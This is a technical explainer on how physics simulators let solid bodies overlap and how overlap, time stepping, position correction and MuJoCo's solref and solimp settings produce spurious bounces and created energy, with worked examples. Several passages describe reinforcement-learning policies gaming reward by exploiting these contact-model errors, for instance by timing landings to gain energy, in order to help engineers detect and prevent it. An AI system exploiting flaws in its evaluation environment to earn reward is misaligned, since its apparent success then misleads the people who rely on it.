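# How Learned Controllers Exploit Soft Contacts and False Bounces in Physics Simulators

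## Why do physics simulators let solid bodies overlap?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move when forces act on them. Roboticists use simulators to test a machine before they build it, and to check a control program before running it on hardware that can break. Many now also use them to produce the control program, by running a learning algorithm on a simulated robot. Most of these simulators treat a robot as a set of rigid bodies, which are solids whose shape never changes. A leg is two or three rigid bodies joined at hinges, and the floor is another, fixed in place.

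Simulated solids often overlap, by anything from a tiny fraction of a millimetre to several centimetres, although real solids cannot. The simulator then pushes them apart, and that push can return more energy than a real surface would. Developers accept the overlap because the alternatives are slow, hard to solve, or awkward for the mathematics people want to do with the simulator.

### One time step

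A simulator advances time in jumps, and the length of one jump is the time step, written $h$. *Computation*, the mathematical chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a simulator common in learning research, calls the time step perhaps the most important number a user can adjust. A step that is too long makes the simulation unstable, and one that is too short adds computation for no real gain in accuracy. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot-hand research, found no simulator paper that states a default time step, though the paper on NVIDIA's Isaac Gym gives 1/120 of a second (about 8 ms) for its tasks with a five-fingered hand.

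Within each step the simulator runs three routines, which Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, separate as rigid-body dynamics, collision detection and contact dynamics. Rigid-body dynamics works out how every part would accelerate under its motors, its joints and gravity if nothing touched anything. Collision detection looks for pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch. Contact dynamics computes the forces between those pairs. The simulator then updates velocity and position in turn:

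$$v' = v + h\,a, \qquad x' = x + h\,v'.$$

This simple update moves the body at the new velocity $v'$ for the whole step without checking again for obstacles in its path.

For each pair, collision detection returns a contact point on each surface, a direction called the contact normal (straight up for a foot on a floor) and a signed distance $\phi$ along that normal. The distance is positive when there is a gap, zero when the surfaces just touch and negative when they overlap. When they overlap, the penetration depth is $\delta = -\phi$. The normal force, $f_n$, pushes the two bodies apart along the normal. Coulomb's law limits friction, the sideways force at a contact, to a coefficient $\mu$ times $f_n$, so a simulator that gets the normal force wrong also gets the friction limit wrong.

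### Controllers and reward training

A controller is the program that decides the simulated body's motor commands. An engineer can write one by hand, or an evolutionary search can produce one. A policy is a controller produced by reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward.

A policy, usually a neural network, takes in numbers such as joint angles and the tilt of the body and outputs motor commands, with some randomness added. The simulator advances, and a short piece of code called the reward function scores the result, for instance by how closely the robot's speed matches a commanded speed. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that commands that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and the loop repeats. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of simulator calls this method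 needs in the billions. No physical robot could supply that many trials. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that in simulation a slip can be repeated a thousand times on demand and a fall damages nothing.

Speed therefore matters a great deal. Abuelsamen reports that training a controller for the well-known task of turning a cube in a robot hand once took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of copies of the scene at once on one graphics processor, reproduced the result in under an hour. A contact model that doubles the computation in each step doubles the total simulation work for every copy.

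The reward function is also the only place where designers specify what they want, and they usually find the gaps in it by watching what training produces. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), on walking with a four-legged robot, rewarded foot clearance and time in the air, then added a large penalty because an earlier policy had driven joints to their limits for a single time step. It penalised thigh and calf contact because that policy had scraped the robot's calves along the ground when walking backwards, and it also penalised force at the feet. But of the 21 methods for turning an object in the hand that Abuelsamen tabulated, only three include any measure of hand-object contact in the reward and none includes the overlap, so a policy trained with these rewards is not penalised for sinking a fingertip into the object.

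### The rule for hard contact

The ideal rule for two rigid surfaces fits on one line:

$$0 \le \phi \;\perp\; f_n \ge 0.$$

The left half forbids overlap. The right half forbids pulling, since a floor can push a foot but cannot pull on it. The sign $\perp$ means the product of the two quantities is zero, so a force can exist only where the gap is closed. This is the Signorini condition, and a contact model that enforces it is called a hard contact. Time-stepping simulators apply the condition to the gap at the end of each step. In Beker and colleagues' form, the gap at the start plus the distance travelled, $\phi + h v'_n$, must not be negative, and the force may be positive only if that sum is zero.

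Under this rule, a body's position doesn't determine the contact force on it. When a 1 kg brick rests on the floor, the gap is zero and the force is 9.8 newtons. If someone pushes down on the brick with another 10 newtons, the gap is still zero but the force is 19.8 newtons. A program therefore has to find the force by solving for the motion of everything connected to the brick at once.

A soft contact, also called a compliant contact, permits overlap and uses it to set the force. The plainest version is the penalty spring. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, write it as

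$$f_n = k\,\delta - c\,\min(v_n, 0) \quad \text{when } \delta \ge 0,$$

and zero otherwise. Here $k$ is a stiffness, $c$ a damping coefficient and $v_n$ the velocity along the normal, negative while the bodies approach. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre the brick settles about 1 mm into the floor, and about 2 mm in when someone leans on it. Now the depth does fix the force. MuJoCo's contacts are soft as well, though it finds the forces by solving an optimisation problem over all contacts together, and two settings named solref and solimp govern how firmly it resists the overlap.

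### Why engines relax the rule

The most visible reason is that simulators advance time in steps. Most check for contacts only once, at the start of each step, so a body can cross a surface before the next check. A foot falling at 2 m/s moves 4 mm in a 2 ms step, about 17 mm in Isaac Gym's step of 1/120 of a second, and 40 mm in a 20 ms step. The overlap can be anywhere from zero to the full distance, depending on where the foot was at the last check before contact, so two nearly identical landings can differ in depth by millimetres.

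There are ways to avoid this overlap, but they all slow the simulation. Event-driven simulators compute the exact moment of each impact. They are more accurate but typically need far more computation, and Schwarke and colleagues judge the exact time out of reach without a drastic increase in computing time. *Dojo* (2022) describes a hard-contact simulator of the same name that works in steps, solving for the configuration at the end of each step and keeping bodies apart at that point. Le Lidec and colleagues are therefore a little too strong in holding that step-based methods cannot avoid penetration unless they move the bodies back out and check for collisions again, which they consider too slow for most robotics. But Dojo runs slowly, on ordinary processors, one scene at a time, which Schwarke and colleagues say limits its use for reinforcement learning.

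A short time step does not guarantee a shallow contact. The Dojo paper reports a test that dropped a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot, onto a floor in both engines. In MuJoCo the feet sank 28 mm with a step of 10 ms and 46 mm with a step of 1 ms; at 100 ms the simulation failed. In Dojo they stayed above the floor by less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre. If travel between checks had caused the overlap in MuJoCo, a step ten times shorter should have cut it to about a tenth. It grew instead, so most of the depth probably came from the softness of the contact as configured. The test is four years old and the makers of a rival engine chose it, so the figures are a poor guide to MuJoCo in general.

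Abuelsamen similarly separates the sources of overlap into motion during the time step, contacts that yield under load, and the error left when a solver stops early. It is unknown which matters most for a grasping hand, and the survey found no paper that reports how far a loaded fingertip sinks into the object it holds.

The second reason is that friction makes hard contact difficult to compute. According to MuJoCo's manual, the standard hard formulation with friction is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The manual adds that this concerns the worst case and that practical solvers often manage well enough. Still, many engines use shortcuts that their documentation barely describes. MuJoCo relaxes the hard-contact rule to make the problem convex, so that it has a single lowest point that standard methods reach reliably. Its developers find ten sweeps of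 a simple solver enough for typical robots. However, the relaxation can also produce a normal force on a sliding body before it touches the floor. By a formula that Le Lidec and colleagues quote for this family of models, the force can act at a distance of $h\,\mu$ times the sliding speed, where $h$ is the time step and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. With a 2 ms step, a coefficient of 0.8 and a slide at 1 m/s, that distance is 1.6 mm.

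Hard contact can also leave the contact forces undetermined. A rigid table on four legs has four unknown upward forces but only three equations of balance, so infinitely many ways of sharing the weight keep the table still. If each leg sinks a little in proportion to its load, only one solution remains. Le Lidec and colleagues note that softness added for this purpose affects the equations exactly as a purely numerical fix would. Whether it also describes real materials is disputed.

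MuJoCo also lets bodies overlap because its designers wanted to recover the forces that produced a recorded motion. This calculation, called inverse dynamics, is useful for planning movements and for fitting a model to data. MuJoCo's manual gives the example of someone pushing on a wall without moving. If the contact is hard, a gentle push and a violent one produce the same motion, so the force cannot be recovered from it. If the contact is soft, a stronger push moves the hand deeper into the wall. MuJoCo therefore does not allow perfectly hard contacts, although a user can come close.

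Another reason to allow overlap is to get useful gradients, which measure how an outcome would change if the motor commands changed slightly. Hard contact switches force on abruptly, and at such a jump the gradient is useless or missing. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) reports that stiff settings imitate hard surfaces but give incorrect gradients when software differentiates the simulator automatically, while soft settings greatly widen the gap between simulation and reality.

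### Three kinds of bounce

When two bodies overlap, the engine must separate them. Removing the whole overlap in one step can require a large separating speed and make the bodies jitter, as Beker and colleagues warn, so engines commonly spread the removal over several steps. This process, called position correction, is one way an overlap can lead to a bounce.

Restitution, $e$, measures how much two bodies bounce. It is the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they came together. The bodies stay together when $e = 0$ and separate as fast as they met when $e = 1$. A ball with $e = 0.5$ dropped from one metre bounces back to 25 cm, because the height it reaches is proportional to the square of its speed.

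In a real bounce, the materials compress on impact, store some of the energy of the fall and return part of it. The rest becomes heat and vibration. An experimenter can measure the bounce by filming a ball dropped on a floor.

A modeller chooses how much a contact bounces by entering a number, the coefficient of restitution $e$. In the usual method, which Le Lidec and colleagues describe, the solver is set to produce a separating velocity of $e$ times the approach velocity. With $e = 0.3$, a foot that lands at 2 m/s leaves at 0.6 m/s. The value may be a bad guess, but anyone can read it in the model and correct it.

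Spurious restitution is a rebound that the surfaces being modelled would not produce. It comes from the contact model, its settings or its arithmetic, so a modeller may intend a landing with no bounce and still see the foot leave the floor. One cause, according to MuJoCo's manual, is a contact spring too stiff for the time step, which would "rebound on impact". A new MuJoCo integrator, which its developers describe as still under active development, by default replaces such a spring with the stiffest one that does not rebound at that time step.

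The same spring can fall under either of the last two headings. Stiffness and damping set to match measurements of a rubber sole produce a deliberate rebound, but the same values produce a spurious one under a steel foot that should land without bouncing.

A policy rewarded for height gets the same reward for a centimetre gained from a real spring as for one gained from a simulator error. *Physical AI* lists overlap and false impulses among the faults that a policy can learn to exploit, and says that the time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the contacts determine which faults exist. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021) is an early report of the problem. It found that policies trained without a reward for gentle contact struck the ground hard at every landing. They did the task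 well in simulation by exploiting weaknesses of the contact model, but did it poorly on the real robot.

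## How does an overlap turn into a bounce?

A 3 kg block that lands at 2 m/s on a soft contact carries 6 joules of kinetic energy, and a surface without bounce would absorb all of it. In a simulator, the block may leave with almost none of that energy, most of it, or more than it had on landing, depending on the contact's damping, the time step, and how the engine removes any remaining overlap.

### A mass on a penalty spring

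The penalty spring is the easiest contact to solve exactly. Let $\dot\delta$ be the rate at which the penetration depth $\delta$ grows, positive on the way in and negative on the way out. With a damper that works in both directions, the normal force is

$$f_n = k\,\delta + c\,\dot\delta,$$

and, leaving gravity out for the moment, Newton's second law gives

$$m\,\ddot\delta = -k\,\delta - c\,\dot\delta.$$

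Suppose there is no damper, so $c = 0$. The force grows in proportion to the depth, from zero to $k\delta$, so its average over the way down is half of $k\delta$. The work that the block does on the spring is therefore

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,\delta^2.$$

The spring stores that energy and can give it back. For compliant constraints in general, *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut, 2024) derives the contact force from a potential energy equal to half the square of the overlap divided by the compliance (the inverse of stiffness).

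The block stops when the spring holds all 6 J. With a stiffness of 12,000 N/m, the value Schwarke and colleagues used under a simulated four-legged robot, that happens at a depth of 32 mm. On the way out, the spring pushes the block with the same force at each depth as on the way in. It returns the full 6 J, so the block leaves at 2 m/s and the restitution is 1.

A damper drains energy at the rate $c\,\dot\delta^2$ for as long as the block moves. How much this matters depends on the stiffness and the mass as well as on $c$, so engineers use the damping ratio

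$$\zeta = \frac{c}{2\sqrt{k\,m}}.$$

At $\zeta = 1$, called critical damping, a mass attached to a spring returns to rest without oscillating. For the 3 kg block this takes a damping coefficient of about 380 newton-seconds per metre. Below that value the depth follows a fading sine wave,

$$\delta(t) = \frac{v_0}{\omega}\,\exp(-\zeta\omega_0 t)\,\sin(\omega t), \qquad \omega_0 = \sqrt{k/m}, \qquad \omega = \omega_0\sqrt{1-\zeta^2},$$

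where $v_0$ is the arrival speed.

The restitution depends on when the collision is taken to end. Until 2007, many simulation papers on granular materials used the formula $\exp(-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2})$, which assumes that the collision ends when the overlap returns to zero, half an oscillation after the landing. That year, Schwager and Pöschel showed in *Coefficient of restitution and linear dashpot model revisited* that the formula is wrong. Late in the rebound, the overlap is small and the block is moving out fast, so the damper's drag exceeds the spring's push. The total force turns negative, meaning that the surface pulls the block back, which a dry floor cannot do.

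The cure is to let the force push but never pull:

$$f_n = \max(0,\; k\,\delta + c\,\dot\delta).$$

The collision now ends when the force reaches zero, while the block is still slightly inside the surface. Zero force means zero acceleration, so setting $\ddot\delta = 0$ in the solution above gives the contact time. Bartz (2022), in *Coefficient of restitution of a linear dashpot on a rigid surface*, writes it as $\arccos(2\zeta^2-1)/\omega$, which is the same as $2\arccos(\zeta)/\omega$. The block's speed at that moment has shrunk by the factor $\exp(-\zeta\omega_0 t)$, and the restitution is

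$$e = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\zeta\,\arccos\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right).$$

The stiffness affects this formula only through $\zeta$, and the arrival speed has no effect. At $\zeta = 0.3$, the block rebounds at 0.45 times its arrival speed, so it keeps about a fifth of its kinetic energy.

A block still bounces slightly when the contact is critically damped. The depth is then $\delta = v_0\,t\,\exp(-\omega_0 t)$, and the force is proportional to $(2 - \omega_0 t)\exp(-\omega_0 t)$, which reaches zero at $t = 2/\omega_0$. At that moment the block is moving outward at $v_0\exp(-2)$, or 0.135 of its arrival speed. The spring and damper would pull a mass fastened to them back to rest, but they can't pull on a block that is only resting on the floor, so it leaves. After landing at 2 m/s, the block departs at 0.27 m/s and rises less than 4 mm. More damping shrinks the hop but never removes it.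 In Schwager and Pöschel's formula for heavy damping, the ratio of departure speed to arrival speed falls off roughly as $1/(4\zeta^2)$.

Schwarke and colleagues used a law with a different damper, which acts only while the bodies approach. The block then loses energy on the way in but none on the way out, when the spring returns all its stored energy. Solving the equation of motion gives a restitution exactly equal to the square root of the one above.

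| Damping ratio | Restitution, force may only push | Restitution by the older formula, force may also pull | Restitution, damper works on approach only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.22 |

A modeller who picks a damping ratio from the older formula will therefore get more bounce than intended, and much more if the engine damps only the approach. Schwarke and colleagues chose a very small damping coefficient, 3 newton-seconds per metre. For a 3 kg load, that gives a damping ratio of about 0.008, and by their published law the block would leave with nearly 99% of its arrival speed. They note that this contact's behaviour changes with the simulated object's mass.

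On a robot, the mass in these formulas is the effective mass at the contact point, which depends on everything connected to the foot and on the joint angles. It is larger when the leg is straight, because a bent leg lets the foot move without accelerating as much of the robot's mass. The same spring and damper can therefore have different damping ratios in the two postures, so a controller can change the bounce by changing the robot's posture.

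When Bartz put gravity back into the equations, the restitution varied with arrival speed. A ball that lands slowly enough comes to rest on the surface instead of rebounding. Bartz compared this result with measurements of a half-kilogram cart bouncing repeatedly on a spring at the end of a sloping track. The cart lost a larger fraction of its speed in its last, slowest bounces, and the models with gravity reproduced this. The data could not distinguish between rules for when contact ends, so they support the effect of gravity better than the no-pull correction, which rests on the argument that a floor cannot pull.

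For the 3 kg block, the relevant speed scale, $g/\omega_0$, is about 0.16 m/s. A landing at 2 m/s is about 13 times faster, so leaving gravity out of the examples changes the results little. Gravity matters more at low speeds, and a simulated foot set down gently on such a spring may stay in contact even though the same foot bounces when it strikes hard.

### What the time step does to the energy

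So far we have assumed that the spring's force changes continuously with depth, but a simulator computes the force once per step and applies that value for the whole step. Researchers in haptics, who build devices that let people feel virtual objects, have studied this effect in virtual walls, where a computer samples the position of a motorised handle at intervals and commands a force that imitates a spring. In *Stable User-Specific Haptic Rendering of the Virtual Wall*, Gillespie and Cutkosky explain why such a wall gives out energy. As the handle moves in, the last sampled depth is shallower than the true one, so the wall pushes too weakly. As the handle moves out, the last sample is too deep, so the wall pushes too hard. A person who presses the wall and lets go therefore does less work than a real spring would require and gets more back.

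More error arises as the handle enters and leaves the wall. The computer detects the contact only at the next sample, when the handle is already inside, so the spring starts out compressed although no work was done to compress it. On the way out, the last force persists after the handle has left the wall. Gillespie and Cutkosky simulated an undamped ball of about a third of a kilogram on a 5,000 N/m wall with 10 ms samples, and the ball bounced higher each time. They add that with damping, it would settle into a steady chatter in which the energy gained per bounce balances the energy lost.

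A physics engine differs from their wall in that it also moves the body in jumps, whereas the real handle moves smoothly between samples. Beker and colleagues note that most engines use the update given earlier, which changes velocity first and then position. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) observes that moving the body at the new velocity rather than the old one often improves stability and energy behaviour. The block shows how much this helps and what it leaves uncorrected.

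With the same 3 kg mass and 12,000 N/m spring, no damper, no gravity and a step of 20 ms, the spring changes the velocity by $h k \delta / m$ each step, which is 80 times the depth in metres. A 20 ms step is long for a robot simulation, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

Suppose that at the last check before contact the block is just above the surface and moving down at 2 m/s. There is no overlap, so the engine applies no force, and the block moves 40 mm into the surface. At the next check the engine finds a depth of 40 mm and applies 480 N for 20 ms. This changes the velocity by 3.2 m/s, from 2 m/s down to 1.2 m/s up, and the block rises 24 mm. It is now 16 mm deep, so the engine applies 192 N, which adds 1.28 m/s. The block then moves up 49.6 mm and clears the surface at 2.48 m/s, and its kinetic energy has increased from 6 J before contact to 9.2 J.

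If the block starts 20 mm higher, it moves 40 mm and ends up 20 mm deep, where the force is 240 N. This changes its velocity by 1.6 m/s, so it is still descending at 0.4 m/s and sinks to 28 mm. The force there is 336 N, which changes the velocity by another 2.24 m/s, and the block leaves at 1.84 m/s with 5.1 J of kinetic energy.

| Height above the surface at the last check before contact | Overlap at the next check | Speed on leaving | Energy compared with arrival |
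|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 40 mm | 2.48 m/s | 54% more |
| 10 mm | 30 mm | 2.16 m/s | 17% more |
| 20 mm | 20 mm | 1.84 m/s | 15% less |
| 27 mm | 13 mm | 1.62 m/s | 35% less |
| 35 mm | 5 mm | 2.14 m/s | 15% more |

The rows differ only in the block's height when the engine last checked for contact. If every height from 0 to 40 mm is equally likely, the block leaves with 6% more energy on average than it arrived with. *Analysis of Contact Instability in the Virtual Wall*, a chapter of Gillespie's thesis, considers late detection separately from the held force. It finds that late detection adds energy on entry and removes it on exit, but Gillespie could not prove that the two balance.

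A controller can do better than the average by choosing when the foot lands. At 2 m/s, a foot travels 20 mm in 10 ms, and a robot can shift its landing by that much by slightly stretching or bending a knee in the air. Landings in a little over half of the possible positions gain energy, so the aim need not be precise. The controller also doesn't need to represent the simulator's clock. If the reward is based on height or speed, training will favour commands that bring the foot down at a moment that gains energy, so the gains add up and the losses become rare.

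How large the effect can be depends on a single number,

$$s = \frac{h^2 k}{m}.$$

While the spring is engaged, the update rule conserves a slightly distorted version of the energy, so an undamped bounce can only multiply the block's energy by a factor between $1 - s/4$ and $1/(1 - s/4)$. In the example $s$ is 1.6, which gives limits of 0.6 and 1.67; the extremes actually reached are 0.65 and 1.54. With a 2 ms step and everything else unchanged, $s$ falls to 0.016 and no landing can gain or lose more than about 0.4% of the energy, which would give a controller very little to exploit. But a stiffer spring or a lighter body raises $s$. A foot with an effective mass of 0.3 kg on a spring of 120,000 N/m brings $s$ back to 1.6 at a 2 ms step, which reproduces the whole table at proportionally smaller depths.

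Above $s = 4$ the limits no longer hold and the contact can throw the body off. If a 1 kg block replaces the 3 kg one in the first landing above, the same 480 N for 20 ms changes the block's velocity by 9.6 m/s, and it leaves at 7.6 m/s with 14 times the energy it arrived with. *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026) gives the same kind of limit for a robot arm that simulates a mass in its control loop. Below a minimum mass, set by the contact stiffness and the control period, the loop injects energy at every step.

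The order of the update matters just as much. If the engine moved the 3 kg block with the old velocity instead of the new one, the block that started just above the surface would leave at 12.1 m/s, and the one that started 20 mm above it would leave at 9.8 m/s. Both would gain speed, so a controller would not need to time the contact.

Adding damping to reduce the bounce can make it worse if the engine computes the damping force from the velocity at the start of the step. Suppose the 3 kg block has critical damping, about 380 newton-seconds per metre. At the first check inside the surface, the damper adds 759 N to the spring's 480 N. Held for 20 ms, the total force changes the velocity by 8.3 m/s, so the block leaves at 6.3 m/s, compared with 0.27 m/s in the exact solution. The damping force initially opposes the motion, but because it is held constant over a long step, it reverses the motion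 and keeps pushing. Le Lidec and colleagues mention implicit integrators, which use the state at the end of the step and stay stable even with stiff forces. A damper's force then shrinks as the velocity does, so it can slow the block without throwing it back.

### Speed added to remove an overlap

Hard-contact engines have no spring to store energy, and they still have to deal with overlap. If the solver only stops bodies from approaching each other, small errors accumulate and resting objects slowly sink into one another, as *Kinetix* (2024), on a two-dimensional physics environment for reinforcement learning, describes. The usual answer is to demand a separating velocity in proportion to the overlap:

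$$v_{\text{sep}} = \beta\,\frac{\delta}{h},$$

where $\beta$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. This form of position correction goes by the name Baumgarte stabilisation. With $\beta = 1$ the engine tries to remove the whole overlap in one step, since $\delta/h$ is the speed that covers a distance $\delta$ in a time $h$. Erin Catto's notes on solvers for the game physics engine Box2D (2024) set the fraction at 0.2 and call the method "cheap, yet crude", because without careful tuning it can create energy and jitter.

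The body keeps the correction speed after the overlap is gone. For a body at rest 10 mm inside a floor, with a fraction of 0.2 and a step of 2 ms, the formula gives a speed of $0.2 \times 0.010 / 0.002 = 1$ m/s. In the first step the body rises 2 mm. At the next check the overlap is 8 mm and the formula gives only 0.8 m/s, but the body is already moving faster than that, and a contact cannot pull it back. It therefore continues at nearly 1 m/s and clears the surface after about five steps. A speed of 1 m/s lifts a body about 5 cm against gravity, though 1 cm would have been enough to clear the floor.

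In an ordinary landing, the overlap is at most $v_0 h$, the distance the body travels in one step, so the correction adds a speed of at most $\beta v_0$, whatever the step size. With $\beta = 0.2$, a foot that lands at 2 m/s leaves at up to 0.4 m/s, depending on where it was at the last check before contact, which is a spurious restitution between 0 and 0.2. *Kinetix* reports that its correction adds some bounce and can slightly raise the restitution of collisions. In Le Lidec and colleagues' formulation, the correction and the modeller's own restitution are separate terms in the same target velocity, so they add up. A surface with restitution set to 0.3 could behave like one set anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

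Overlaps from other causes have no such limit. They can arise when a scene starts with bodies placed inside one another, when other contacts force a body into a surface, or when collision detection reports an overlap that does not exist. A shorter time step makes the bodies separate faster, because the engine pushes them the same distance apart in less time. The 10 mm overlap that gives 1 m/s at a 2 ms step gives 0.1 m/s at 20 ms.

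Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, measured the last of these. In a benchmark where a robot arm puts a can into a basket, they found 99 events in which the can shot out after the arm had let go. At the moment of ejection, the engine reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the thin basket wall, although the can had moved less than 1 mm in that step. In the 35 episodes they traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were actually a median of 15 mm apart. The false overlap arose because a fixed threshold in the collision routine mishandled the small triangles of the thin wall. The engine removed the whole overlap in one 4 ms step, which by the formula with $\beta = 1$ should give 5.4 m/s, but the can's velocity changed by 4.36 m/s.

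The agreement is good for such a simple formula, but still rough. Zhou and colleagues also placed the can at 300 resting poses inside the basket, with no robot present, and the median exit speed was 8.77 m/s, more than the overlap divided by the time step. Capping the speed at which the engine may separate bodies gave stronger evidence of the cause than the size of the exit speed did. With a cap of 1 m/s, the median exit speed fell to 1.36 m/s, and with a cap of 0.1 m/s it fell to 0.14 m/s and no can left the basket.

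One way to clear an overlap without leaving this speed behind is to shift the positions directly and keep the correction out of the velocities. *Uncertainty Quantification Study of a Re-entry Breakup* (2026), which models colliding fragments of a spacecraft, compares this method with velocity correction, which recovers strongly from intersections but adds unphysical energy. The position shift instead moves the bodies apart in a small "teleportation" after the collision. Catto describes another method, relaxation, in which the engine solves the contacts with the correction, moves the bodies, and then solves the contacts again without the correction, which removes the extra speed. Catto considers this computationally demanding but a dramatic improvement.

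Even these methods add some energy because, as Catto points out, no engine can resolve an overlap without moving something. Lifting a 3 kg body 10 mm out of the floor raises its potential energy by 0.3 J, compared with the 1.5 J that the velocity correction in the earlier example gives the same body.

### Returned energy and created energy

A contact can bounce too much without breaking any law of physics. Whether it breaks one depends on its energy balance. *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation* (2026) states that, for contact laws in general, the energy stored in the contact changes at the rate at which the bodies do work on it, minus a dissipation that is never negative. A contact that satisfies this condition is called passive. Gillespie and Cutkosky define a passive system as one from which nobody can extract more energy than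 it held at the start.

In continuous time, the penalty spring adds no energy. It stores $\tfrac{1}{2}k\delta^2$ and dissipates energy at a rate of $c\,\dot\delta^2$. The rule against pulling only discards energy. At critical damping, the spring still holds about 7% of the impact energy when the block leaves, and the block never gets it. *Contact-Implicit Modeling and Simulation of a Snake Robot* (2025) makes the same point for a many-jointed robot on damped, yielding ground, where the contacts introduce no artificial energy apart from what the elastic parts store and release.

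A passive surface can still be badly wrong. If a hard floor should return 2% of the energy of a landing and the simulated one returns 97%, the simulation has spurious restitution although every joule came from the robot. A body with its motors off will never bounce above the height from which it fell. A robot that pushes with its legs is another matter, because it can do what a child does on a trampoline. Suppose that its legs add an amount of work $W$ at each landing and that the surface returns a fraction $e^2$ of the energy of the fall. The hops grow until the energy at take-off is

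$$E = \frac{W}{1 - e^2}.$$

On a critically damped contact, $e^2$ is 0.018 and each hop has only slightly more energy than the legs supplied for it. With the stiffness and damping that Schwarke and colleagues published, and a 3 kg load, $e^2$ is about 0.976 and the energy of the hops grows to about 41 times $W$, if nothing else in the robot loses energy. The trampoline-like jumps that their policies learned can therefore be explained without any created energy.

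A surface that creates energy imposes no such limit and needs no work from the legs. When the 3 kg block arrives with 6 J and leaves with 9.2 J, the simulator's arithmetic has added 3.2 J. When the engine pushes a motionless 3 kg body out of the floor at 1 m/s, the position correction adds 1.5 J. A controller that relies on returned energy has to keep pushing, and damping determines the height at which it settles. With created energy, a controller can keep gaining height for as long as it can repeat the right landing or overlap.

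## What do MuJoCo's solref and solimp settings do?

How high a body bounces off a penalty spring depends on the spring's stiffness, its damping coefficient and the body's mass. Instead of entering these values for each contact, MuJoCo users normally set two lists of numbers, solref and solimp. Solref holds a time constant and a damping ratio, and solimp holds five numbers that define the impedance $d$, a value between 0 and 1. In practice, solref mostly determines how far a landing body sinks and how much it bounces, while solimp mostly determines how far a body sinks under a steady load.

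The *Modeling* chapter of MuJoCo's manual contains the formulas that turn `solref` and `solimp` into a force. Unless stated otherwise, the worked examples below apply them to a single frictionless contact.

### A blend of two accelerations

At every step, MuJoCo computes the acceleration that the bodies would have along the contact normal if the contact did not exist. This is the unconstrained acceleration, $a_u$. Counting upward as positive, a block in free fall has $a_u = -g$. MuJoCo also computes a reference acceleration, the one that a spring and damper would produce:

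$$a_{\text{ref}} = k\,\delta + b\,\dot\delta.$$

This looks like the penalty spring, but it gives an acceleration instead of a force. The stiffness $k$ therefore has units of $1/\text{s}^2$ and the damping $b$ has units of $1/\text{s}$, and neither includes mass.

While the contact pushes, the acceleration that results is a weighted average of the two:

$$a = d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,a_u.$$

With an impedance of 0.95, the resulting acceleration is 95% reference and 5% unconstrained. If the reference acceleration is lower than the unconstrained one, the contact would have to pull to reach it, so the force is zero and the body moves freely. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), the developers added an optional adhesive force in July 2026 that lets contacts pull, for modelling sticky surfaces.

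The average comes out of a minimisation. For a block of mass $m$ on one contact, MuJoCo finds the acceleration $a$ that makes

$$m\,(a - a_u)^2 + \frac{1}{R}\,(a - a_{\text{ref}})^2$$

as small as possible. The first term grows as the block departs from its free motion and the second as it departs from the reference motion. The number $R$, called the regulariser, sets the exchange rate between them. As $R$ approaches zero the second term dominates and the contact becomes hard. MuJoCo computes the regulariser from the impedance:

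$$R = \frac{1-d}{d}\,\hat{A}.$$

$\hat{A}$ is the estimated acceleration of the contact point per newton of force, which is $1/m$ for a free block. Substituting $R = (1-d)/(d\,m)$ into the expression above and minimising gives exactly the weighted average. When a robot has several contacts, MuJoCo minimises the total over all of them, and the weighted average then holds only approximately for each contact.

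A penalty spring must compress enough to support a resting body's full weight. In MuJoCo, the weighting cancels 95% of gravity without any compression, so the spring supports only the remaining 5%. With the default settings, a MuJoCo contact sags by about 0.2 mm under gravity, while a pure spring of the same stiffness would sag by nearly 4 mm.

### Depth under a steady load

The impedance can change with depth. The five solimp numbers are the impedance at first touch, $d_0$; the impedance at full depth, $d_w$; the depth $w$ at which it gets there; and a midpoint $x_m$ and power $p$ that shape the curve in between:

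$$d(\delta) = d_0 + (d_w - d_0)\,y(\delta/w),$$

$$y(x) = \frac{x^p}{x_m^{\,p-1}} \;\text{ for } x \le x_m, \qquad y(x) = 1 - \frac{(1-x)^p}{(1-x_m)^{p-1}} \;\text{ for } x_m < x \le 1,$$

with $y = 1$ beyond that. The defaults are 0.9, 0.95, 0.001, 0.5 and 2, so the impedance is 0.9 when the surfaces meet, 0.925 at a depth of half a millimetre, and 0.95 from one millimetre on. MuJoCo clamps every impedance to the range from 0.0001 to 0.9999.

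When a block is set down gently on a floor with default contact settings, the floor supports 90% of its weight as soon as the surfaces touch, so the contact force jumps. For users who need smooth derivatives, MuJoCo's manual recommends an impedance that starts at zero, which makes the force grow continuously with penetration depth.

To find the resting overlap, set the acceleration and the velocity to zero. If the impedance is constant and solref holds a time constant $T$ and a damping ratio $\zeta$, the answer is

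$$\delta = g\,(1-d)\,T^2\,\zeta^2.$$

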